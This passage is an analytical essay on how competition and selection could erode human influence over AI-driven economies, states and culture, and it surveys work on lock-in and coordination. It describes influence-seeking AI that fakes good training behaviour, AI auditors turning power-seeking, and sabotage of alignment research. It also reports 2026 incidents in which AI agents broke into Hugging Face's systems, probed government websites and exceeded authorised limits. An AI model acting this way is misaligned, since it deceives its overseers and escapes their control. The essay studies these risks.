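OpenAI's handling of a later model comes closer. In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Here a trait did affect what was copied, because this failing kept the model from spreading to the public. The designers did the selecting, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

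It was also a case in which the tests caught the problem and the company accepted a delay. Competitors didn't have to accept a similar delay. Shelving a model keeps it from customers, but its traits can still reach them if the company builds the next version from it.

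## How competition could remove human influence without a takeover, from 2025

A company can shelve a dangerous model only while people still decide what the company releases. Competition might gradually take such decisions away from people, without any machine escaping or rebelling. A January 2025 paper gave the fullest account of how this could happen, though much of the reasoning had already appeared in two earlier essays.

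### Patterns that gain influence

Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2013 that selection favours patience, described a less hopeful future in *What failure looks like* (2019). His first worry is that machine learning, which improves programs by trial and error, works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by catching burglars or by making it harder to file a complaint. If the second method is easier and the mayor looks only at the number, software that searches for ways to lower it will find that method. Christiano expects similar trouble with corporate profits and with laws that only seem to help. People would still get richer for a while, so even well-informed observers might disagree about whether anything was wrong.

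His second worry is about influence-seeking behaviour, like that of corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He thinks training could produce similar behaviour in AI systems. A system that seeks influence has good reason to score well in training, because developers deploy the systems that score well. Its results would look just like those of a system that only tries to do its job.

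Power-seekers can come to dominate an organisation without copying themselves. Suppose a tenth of a bank's junior managers care mainly about power, and each of them is twice as likely as the others to win each promotion. After five rounds of promotion, they hold 78% of the top jobs, although none of them has trained a successor. Each manager keeps the trait from one promotion to the next, which has much the same effect as heredity, although this isn't strictly natural selection because nobody inherits anything.

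Real banks have auditors and regulators to catch such people. Christiano calls these defences "immune systems" and thinks they work only while the defenders understand more than the people or programs they check. Once AI systems can outthink human auditors, the auditors have to be AI systems too, and those auditors may also start seeking influence.

Christiano was unsure how often training would produce influence-seekers. Developers improve AI systems in small steps, so they might give a system the right goals before it is clever enough to fake them. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would nearly always appear even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

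### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario with no villain. Software companies sell programs that can manage staff. Firms that use them make faster and better deals, so other firms have to use them too. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with one another, in raw materials, construction and robots, until together they can operate without anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web.

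For a long time, people benefit from the web. Workers retire on generous terms, goods are very cheap, and regulators can't show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the web isn't serving their long-term interests, they depend on it too much to stop it. It eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes who does what. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. The outcome is the same because the competition to produce more remains. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the wanderer catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Shutting down one reckless company may therefore achieve little, because another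 can take its place.

A fully automated firm could join the web and still do what its shareholders want, and shareholders need oxygen. If they let their firms use it up, it must be because each firm's owners receive all of its profit but suffer only a small part of the damage. Governments have sometimes solved this kind of problem. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Critch's ending requires governments to fail at this for a long time. He argues that they might, because countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose their importance.

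### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalised these concerns, arguing that humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in all three. A later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as a position paper, which presents an argument rather than experimental results.

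"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways in which people keep large institutions serving their interests. One is explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is institutions' dependence on people to function. In November 1989, for example, officers at a Berlin Wall crossing opened the gate to a crowd without orders to do so. The East German government had never given its citizens a real vote, but it needed guards who were willing to stop them from leaving.

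Firms pay people because they need workers, who then spend their wages on what they want. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors, whatever its managers think of the change. As wages shrink, people have less influence over what firms produce. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, from a worse one, in which they can no longer afford necessities.

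Culture has depended on people even more fundamentally, because songs, jokes and doctrines have needed living people to carry them. A doctrine that told all its followers to stop eating would soon disappear. This limit has never guaranteed good ideas, but it has ruled out some of the worst. AI systems that both produce and consume culture would remove that limit. An ideology hostile to human life could then spread among machines without losing its carriers.

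States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If a state automates its army and tax office, it no longer has soldiers who might desert or tax officials who might leak the office's secrets to a newspaper.

The three losses can reinforce one another. The companies that run the economy could use their wealth to influence governments, making it harder for voters to correct the economy through taxes and regulation. AI-made news and entertainment could persuade people that handing over more decisions is sensible or even noble. Governments that resisted might fall behind rivals that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the result would be practically irreversible.

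The same links could also preserve human influence. Voters who are still rich and well informed can protect their property, and property helps them stay informed. So the links alone don't show whether people will keep or lose influence. The paper's argument depends on its claim that AI weakens people's position in all three domains at about the same time.

If that claim is right, Garfinkel's doubt about whether democracy can outlast the need for human labour extends to markets and culture.

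### Where the taxes come from

An invented example shows how a state's dependence on its workers could change. The state taxes income from labour at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 20%. Its economy triples in size, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Labour income | 60 | 15 |
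| Capital income | 40 | 285 |
| Tax from labour | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 57 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 61.5 |
| Part of revenue that comes from labour | 69% | 7% |

A government that drives its workers abroad or into idleness loses more than two-thirds of its revenue before automation, but 7% after it. The loss before automation is probably even larger, because factories without workers earn little.

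Workers' income after tax falls from 42 to 10.5. The government could pay them the missing 31.5 and still have 30 left for everything else, compared with 26 before. So after automation the state can easily afford to look after people, but it has one fewer reason to do so.

Politicians who need votes still have to please people who pay no tax. Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence, since they have mostly stopped working but remain among the most influential voters in many rich countries. But voters' influence depends on losers accepting election results. If a president cancelled an election, officials, soldiers and striking workers could bring the government to a halt, unless machines had replaced them. Machines could also refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do, so much depends on who decides which orders they obey.

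### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil exporters. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a warning, because a government that doesn't need to tax its people may not need to listen to them.

The evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and concluded in 2001 that reliance on oil exports tends to make a country less democratic. He found some support for the idea that oil-reliant governments use low taxes and generous spending to relieve pressure for democracy, and that they spend more on internal security.

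But oil exporters may differ from other countries in many ways. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, some from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the income goes straight to the government.

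That makes the comparison with AI less direct, because most of the income from AI would probably go first to private companies. A government that taxed those companies would depend on them, and they might gain the influence that workers had lost.

Norway discovered large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large new income if they are in place before the money arrives. But most Norwegian adults kept working and paying tax, and their government still needed them as soldiers and officials. Oil replaces some of the revenue a state would otherwise raise from its people, but AI might also replace them as workers, soldiers and officials, so the comparison may understate the danger.

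Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, but little say in who governs. These countries show that people without political power can survive and live comfortably, at least while their rulers think those benefits are worth paying for.

### Ownership and truthful advisers

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, published the most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in August 2025. Like Hanson, he accepts that wages could disappear but expects people to live on what they own, with help if necessary from a tax on AI income. He adds that AI systems would have little money to buy influence, either because they earn no wages or because copying them drives their wages down.

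This reply is a better reason to think that people as a group would keep economic power than that most individuals would. The richest tenth of American households own well over four-fifths of the shares that households hold. Davidson agrees that economic power would probably become very concentrated, but denies that everyone would lose it.

Davidson sees the same gap in the argument about states. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the countries where those companies work. If AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its users want, each of these people could have a truthful adviser, far cleverer than any human, to warn them when they were about to lose everything to competition. He thinks they could agree to hold back, because the group is small and its members deal with one another repeatedly. At worst, they could wait in bunkers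 while their AI delegates competed, and afterwards take what the delegates had won. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the paper answered that the people at the top of an institution often don't control it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the name of the British king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. AI systems inside a ministry might similarly serve the ministry's established aims and treat the minister's approval as a formality.

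Critics of this comparison pointed out that English kings did not give up power peacefully. Charles I was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If human owners gave up control only after a similar struggle, the outcome would be closer to an ordinary AI takeover. This seems a fair objection to the idea that people always lose power without noticing. But Britain's later monarchs gave up most of their remaining power without a war, perhaps because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones.

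The paper's defenders also doubted that leaders would hold back. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI systems do as they please afterwards. Each leader who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse, since those who refuse may not last long enough to benefit. Even if all the leaders want a truce, they have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no division they all think is fair.

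The two sides disagree partly about what counts as aligned. The defenders mean systems that do what their developers want and handle conflicts between those wishes tolerably well, and they think people could still lose control. Davidson thinks such systems would remove most of the danger. He also suspects that AI wouldn't stay half-aligned for long, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment for years. They would either improve it steadily or turn out to be sabotaging the research, which is the older and more familiar danger.

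The weak point here is that people have to want the improvement, and Davidson himself describes a world in which they don't. About twenty companies offer advanced AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People get used to AI systems pursuing projects of their own and take warnings as insults. Truthful systems are still for sale, but the people who buy them tend to disapprove of the race, start fewer AI companies and control a shrinking part of the economy. In this scenario, selection acts on people's beliefs as well as on firms, and no AI has to seek power.

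### Who decides what people want

Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have the money, because producers have to please them. He adds that people who consume harmful material will visibly do badly, so others will imitate those who are flourishing.

Culture helps to form people's preferences, which the usual economic picture takes as given. A company whose AI systems write most of what a child reads can influence what that child will want to buy at thirty. Davidson replies that people would own these systems, but that may not help much, since people already own the companies that produce clickbait.

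A more hopeful argument is that AI would make witty writing cheap to produce. The French court read Voltaire although he mocked it, partly because few writers who flattered the court were as witty. With AI, even if groups that want people to stay in charge paid for only 1% of what AI systems write, that might be enough to produce work as entertaining as anything on the other side. Readers could then choose by what they find convincing or appealing. The argument is weaker if a few companies decide what appears on everyone's screen, because readers need to see both sides.

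### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and in which every feedback loop makes things worse. In real societies, he says, people notice what is happening, form movements and fight back, so the future should have more turning points than Kulveit and colleagues allow.

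Jedlička stresses that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause upheaval before AI is able to take control. He calls this a social singularity. It might stop the gradual loss of human influence, or it might lead to a conflict that does great damage of its own.

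Christiano had foreseen popular demands for reform but expected them to be badly aimed. He also thought that countries which "really put on the brakes" would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He and Jedlička disagree mainly about timing. Strikes lose nearly all their power once employers no longer need workers, so resistance has its best chance early, when the harm is still hard to see. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that people can wait and deal with the problems as they emerge, although he is right that they will understand those problems better by then.

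### Whether a rich society can afford people

Another reply is that people would be an expense, but a trivial one. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, grants much of this in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He imagines a small group of people who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. He doubts that their property rights would be secure, because they produce and decide nothing, but he says keeping them alive would be "very cheap".

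That fits the earlier example of a community whose fixed cost of supporting its people became trivial as its wealth grew. A country that abandoned its people to save that cost would gain almost no advantage over its rivals.

But the cost of supporting people stays trivial only if what they need stays cheap, and the supply of land, unlike that of robots, can't grow much. A hectare of solar panels can already bring in many times the revenue of a hectare of wheat, and farmers still grow wheat because there is enough land for both. If powering machines came to require all the sunny land, farmers would have to match what solar operators would pay for it. Food could then become expensive even in an enormously rich economy, and the cost of supporting people might grow along with the economy.

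So the reply is strong as long as land is plentiful or the law sets some aside for people. It is a better argument that people will survive and live comfortably than that they will keep their influence, because a society may willingly support people it no longer consults.

### Labour's share and delegation so far

Workers' share of income is falling in the United States, but AI has probably had little to do with it yet. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that labour's share of business income outside farming fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since put it at about 53%, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

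Most of this fall happened before companies could buy useful AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and more recently to automation and "potentially" AI. By Haver Analytics' measure, which excludes certain taxes, labour's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. Haver notes that AI is widely expected to push the share down further, but says this "hasn't happened yet". Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, likewise thinks the recent gains in American productivity predate AI.

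The fall is also much smaller than the one in the tax example. With a labour share of 53%, the government in that example would still draw 63% of its revenue from workers. Wages can rise even as the labour share falls, if profits rise faster.

There is less evidence about how far people are handing over decisions. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users gave its Claude model a whole task to complete had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. This figure covers only one product, and users who delegate a task may still check the result. They can also usually take the work back, while the paper's argument is about the point at which people no longer can.

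Advice to politicians is closer to what worries Kulveit and colleagues. In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. Newspapers and researchers criticised him, the kind of resistance Jedlička expects. Kristersson was also free to ignore the advice, and he faced an election the following year.

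## What could stop selection, and the record of 2026

Swedish voters can dismiss a prime minister who relies too heavily on AI, but they have no say over the countries Sweden competes with. If Sweden grew more slowly because it kept people in charge, rivals that didn't would gain on it every year. In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe called the long-run danger "value erosion", meaning the permanent loss of much of the future's value through competition.

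Dafoe, a political scientist, starts from the familiar worry that AI developers who fear losing a race will skimp on safety. He argues that competitors can sacrifice anything else people value in the same way if it hinders performance, and suggests that economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. He thinks that in the long run competition could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values.

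Dafoe compares such risks to the harm that followed the combustion engine, including urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to name anyone who could have prevented these by being more careful. Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he described how the pressure works. A group with an advantage eventually forces the others to adopt its methods or takes their resources, roughly as farmers did with foragers.

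Assadi's evolutionary future counts as value erosion only if it falls far short of what was possible. Assadi doesn't object to competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, or to a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied.

He argues that any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

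### A government for the whole world

A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but harm everyone else. It would be the most familiar example of what Bostrom calls a singleton. Assadi finds the historical evidence mixed on whether one is likely to form. Single cells gave rise to animals, some of which formed colonies, and bands of foragers gave way to cities and then empires. If that trend continued, it would end in a single state, but no state has ever ruled the whole world.

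Countries might hand over power voluntarily, though international bodies can't yet use force against those that defy them. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country that seeks nuclear weapons, but it has no army. Assadi adds that a world government might come from a movement nobody expects. Someone in the year 600 wondering who would unite the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

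One country might instead conquer the rest. Assadi imagines faster growth raising a country's share of the world economy from about 15%, roughly that of China or the United States, to 95%. This would take about 235 years if the country grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else. It would take about 25 years with a gap of 20 points, which probably only something like full automation could produce.

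Wealth might not be enough, however. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it influence out of proportion to its economy. And a country with a reliable shield against nuclear missiles might conquer the others without being much richer than they are.

A world government would also have to last. One that split into rival states after a million years would have governed for about a thousandth of the billion years or so that Earth may remain habitable. Hanson expects such a government to decay, but Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears that a worldwide tyranny could be very stable. Its rulers could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them.

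Competition could also continue inside the government, where power-seekers might win promotion, as in the bank example. So Assadi claims only that a world government would make it possible for people to choose their future.

### Agreements between rivals

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, and every day each fisher moved to the next spot. The fishers watched one another, so nobody outside the community had to enforce the scheme. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used cases like this to show that people can protect a shared resource without a state to compel them.

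Governments have more to hide than fishers do. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $10 billion. If both think the first country has a 60% chance of winning, it expects to gain $50 billion by fighting and the second expects $30 billion. Any division that gives the first country between $50 billion and $70 billion is better for both than war.

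But suppose the first country has a secret weapon and puts its chances at 80%, while the second thinks they are even. The first now wants at least $70 billion, and the second will give up at most $60 billion. The first could close the gap by revealing its weapon, but then its rival could prepare a defence.

Assadi, who takes this analysis of war from the political scientist James Fearon, hopes that technology might help. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors could help leaders show that they mean what they say. Assadi admits that technology might help liars just as much.

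Even if two countries agree on the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a bargain. The country that receives 60% of the territory becomes stronger and may return for the rest. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should place large sums in escrow, where a third party holds the money and withholds it from any country that cheats. Assadi thinks peace treaties could work the same way.

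Suppose a government would gain $5 billion by breaking a treaty but would forfeit the $8 billion it has deposited with a third party if inspectors caught it. If the chance of being caught is 70%, the expected loss is $5.6 billion and cheating isn't worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is only $4 billion, and the government has a reason to cheat. The deposit has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. This could work for fishing quotas or emissions, but no country could afford a large enough deposit if cheating would give it lasting military supremacy. The third party would also need protection from the countries whose money it held.

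Rivals might instead jointly build a machine with the power to enforce their agreement. Bostrom and Shulman have called such machines "treaty bots". But each side would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest that Assadi cites, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked harmless but secretly helped one side to cheat. The winning program changed how much data the inspection analysed. An object with very little nuclear material could then pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

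Some AI researchers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by reading one another's code. Assadi doubts it, because the code of a system that learned its behaviour from data may be about as hard to interpret as a brain.

Agreement would be easier if people wanted the same things. Assadi suggests that as people get richer, they may have less to gain from fighting over what remains. Forethought doubts a related hope, that very rich people will spend most of their wealth on others. It estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Some people may want galaxies as collector's items or monuments to themselves, and no amount of wealth would end a contest over who owns the most.

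### Protection by distance

The third condition is that defence is much easier than attack. A group can then live as it likes and ignore its competitors, without any agreement between them. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders of the Indian Ocean, who kept hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over most good land on the major continents. Farmers couldn't yet cross the ocean to reach them.

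Distance protected the islanders for thousands of years, until ships improved. After the British settled the islands in 1858, the number of people known as the Great Andamanese fell from several thousand to a few dozen. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by hunting and gathering and drive visitors away with arrows. India could easily overpower them, but Indian law forbids outsiders to approach. The surviving islanders now depend on the restraint of a stronger society.

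This makes it risky to rely on any defence that a later invention could defeat. A permanent advantage may not be possible until invention slows down, or until the expansion of the universe puts groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, which *AGI and Lock-in* estimates is about 150 billion years away. Groups that wanted to use such an advantage might also have to postpone consumption for a very long time, as patient altruists would.

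### A lower bound and what it assumes

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers, so those in the table are only illustrative. The last column allows for a 10% chance that people go extinct or lose control to AI first, which multiplies the bound by 0.9.

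| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | Lower bound | After a 10% chance of earlier disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Assadi concludes that someone needs very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. The last row suggests that moderate confidence would be enough if it covers all three conditions. Someone who is 80% sure of a world government, 80% sure of coordination if that fails, and 80% sure of strong defence if both fail gets a bound below 1%.

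The conditions also affect one another. If attack were easy, somebody would be more likely to conquer the world. So the lasting absence of a world government would be some evidence that defence is strong, which should lower the third number.

The weaker part of the calculation is its assumption that selection will decide the future if all three conditions are absent. The traits that selection favours might change too often for any one way of life to take over, or patient altruists might keep pace with their rivals. Competition might also lead to something that people would have chosen anyway, in which case the future wouldn't count as evolutionary. The three conditions are also demanding. A world with patchy treaties and a modest advantage for defence meets none of them, but the treaties and the advantage together might still protect a good deal.

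If the chance of an evolutionary future when all three conditions are absent is only 50%, the first row gives about 0.09 instead of 0.19. But people might have a world government and still fail to control what spreads, which would raise the total. The estimate from Assadi's formula could therefore be too high or too low, and the formula is most useful for showing what an optimist has to believe.

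An attempt to stop selection could also fail by coming too late. Assadi notes that competition can change what people want as well as how they behave. If it has already done so by the time someone stops it, the people making the choice will have values that competition has shaped.

### Using AI to hold values still

Advanced AI might allow people to stop selection much more completely. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep values fixed for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim such lock-in is feasible, but not that it is likely.

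First, the values have to be copied accurately. An institution could store whole minds that understand its principles, keep copies in many places and compare the copies to correct errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the chance that two or more get it wrong is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that three or more get it wrong is about one in 10^17. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the copies can't all be kept in one building, where a single meteorite could hit them all. Near-perfect copying would remove one source of the variation that selection needs.

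The harder problem is that an AI system can change its mind as it learns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting a copy of the original for each important decision. Several copies could learn the background in different ways, discuss the case and vote. Voting removes random drift, but doesn't help if an argument misleads every copy in the same way. A sufficiently cautious institution might therefore ban some kinds of philosophy, or stop technological progress. The three are less certain about this step than about the copying, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift.

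The institution must also prevent anyone from overthrowing it. AI soldiers and officials that shared its goals would not desert or rebel, and AI guards could watch everyone else. By one rough estimate, enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having one AI guard watch each person around the clock would cost about $88,000 per person a year. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. After twenty years, the yearly cost would fall to about $2,400 per person at the slowest of those rates and about a dollar at the fastest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

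Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how two countries could use the same technology without merging. They would build an AI to enforce a treaty and make sure every military and police robot on both sides obeyed it. This would stop either country from breaking its promises, but only if each could check the other's machines for hidden instructions. The warhead contest shows how difficult that may be. So AI doesn't remove the need for Assadi's conditions, though it could make a world government, a treaty or a strong defence last much longer once people had one.

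MacAskill also argues that leaders needn't make their power permanent in one step. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten of these periods, or about 10,000 years. If the risk halves each period, starting from 10%, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

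### The price of permanence

A government that can prevent unwanted change can also preserve its mistakes. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to copy his mind and fill the army, the police and the Politburo with duplicates. A future dictator might not need to frighten people, because engineers could design the next generation to love the regime. MacAskill adds that dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic.

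Well-meaning people could do lasting damage too. MacAskill suggests that some moral progress may happen because old people die and younger ones start afresh. If parents or governments could choose children's values exactly, the prejudices of one generation might last for ever. People with this power in 1700 might have used it to preserve slavery.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making institutions stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as voting and moral reflection. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) likewise recommends adapting existing liberal institutions to the far future rather than inventing radical new ones. This seems the best compromise available, but it limits how far anyone can stop selection. Voters can correct a mistake only if they are free to support different ideas, and then the ideas that win votes will spread, including some that are bad in other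 ways. A constitution could narrow this competition without ending it, for instance by protecting basic rights.

Meeting another civilisation could restart selection. If neither side could invade the other's territory, each might keep its own values. If invasion were possible, an institution that had given up weapons research or economic growth for stability could lose to one that hadn't. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that people won't see another civilisation for billions of years, so this possibility limits how long lock-in could last more than it casts doubt on whether lock-in could happen.

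### What developers and governments did in 2026

Dafoe predicted in 2020 that any detailed plan for controlling AI internationally written many years in advance would almost certainly fail. He was thinking of the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to place nuclear weapons under international control, which depended on technical details, espionage and the characters of a few officials. He still thought planning was worthwhile, because it would produce people who knew the subject when governments needed them. By 2026, AI developers had begun to face the problem in practice.

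In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is a small example of the early retreat from protective policies that Bostrom had feared. Anthropic had made the pledge alone and put no money in escrow, so it could withdraw the pledge without anyone else's agreement. But the change doesn't show that Anthropic would refuse a pause that also bound its competitors.

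Developers did delay some training that summer. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses count against the idea that competition always prevents companies from stopping. However, each company was responding to its own failures and could resume whenever it chose.

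On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. A company may sincerely want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone. It may also want rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, and the request alone can't show which motive is stronger.

Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

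This is the clearest case in the record of one competitor matching another's concession. Hidden information makes agreements difficult, and evaluators could reduce it by giving each company better grounds for believing what the other said about its safeguards. But a company can admit inspectors and still go as fast as before. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

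OpenAI made a larger sacrifice later that month. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Its competitors kept going. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. It is too early to know how far OpenAI fell behind, or whether it would pause again if it fell far behind.

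On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. This is better than separate promises because all six rivals accepted the same measures at once, so none of them falls behind by paying for an auditor. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also vowed that week never to "stifle" AI. A company that breaks the accord risks its reputation, which serves as the deposit in the escrow example. That may be enough to make a company hire an auditor, but probably not to make it give up a decisive lead.

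Even a binding American law would leave China free to continue. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American networks, the Chinese government could use the channel to say quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack, and the American government might believe it.

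Neither government has to give up anything to take part in such a conversation. Under an agreement to limit training, however, each would lose ground if the other cheated. They would need a way to inspect each other's data centres, and each would have to trust inspection software that the other had helped to write.
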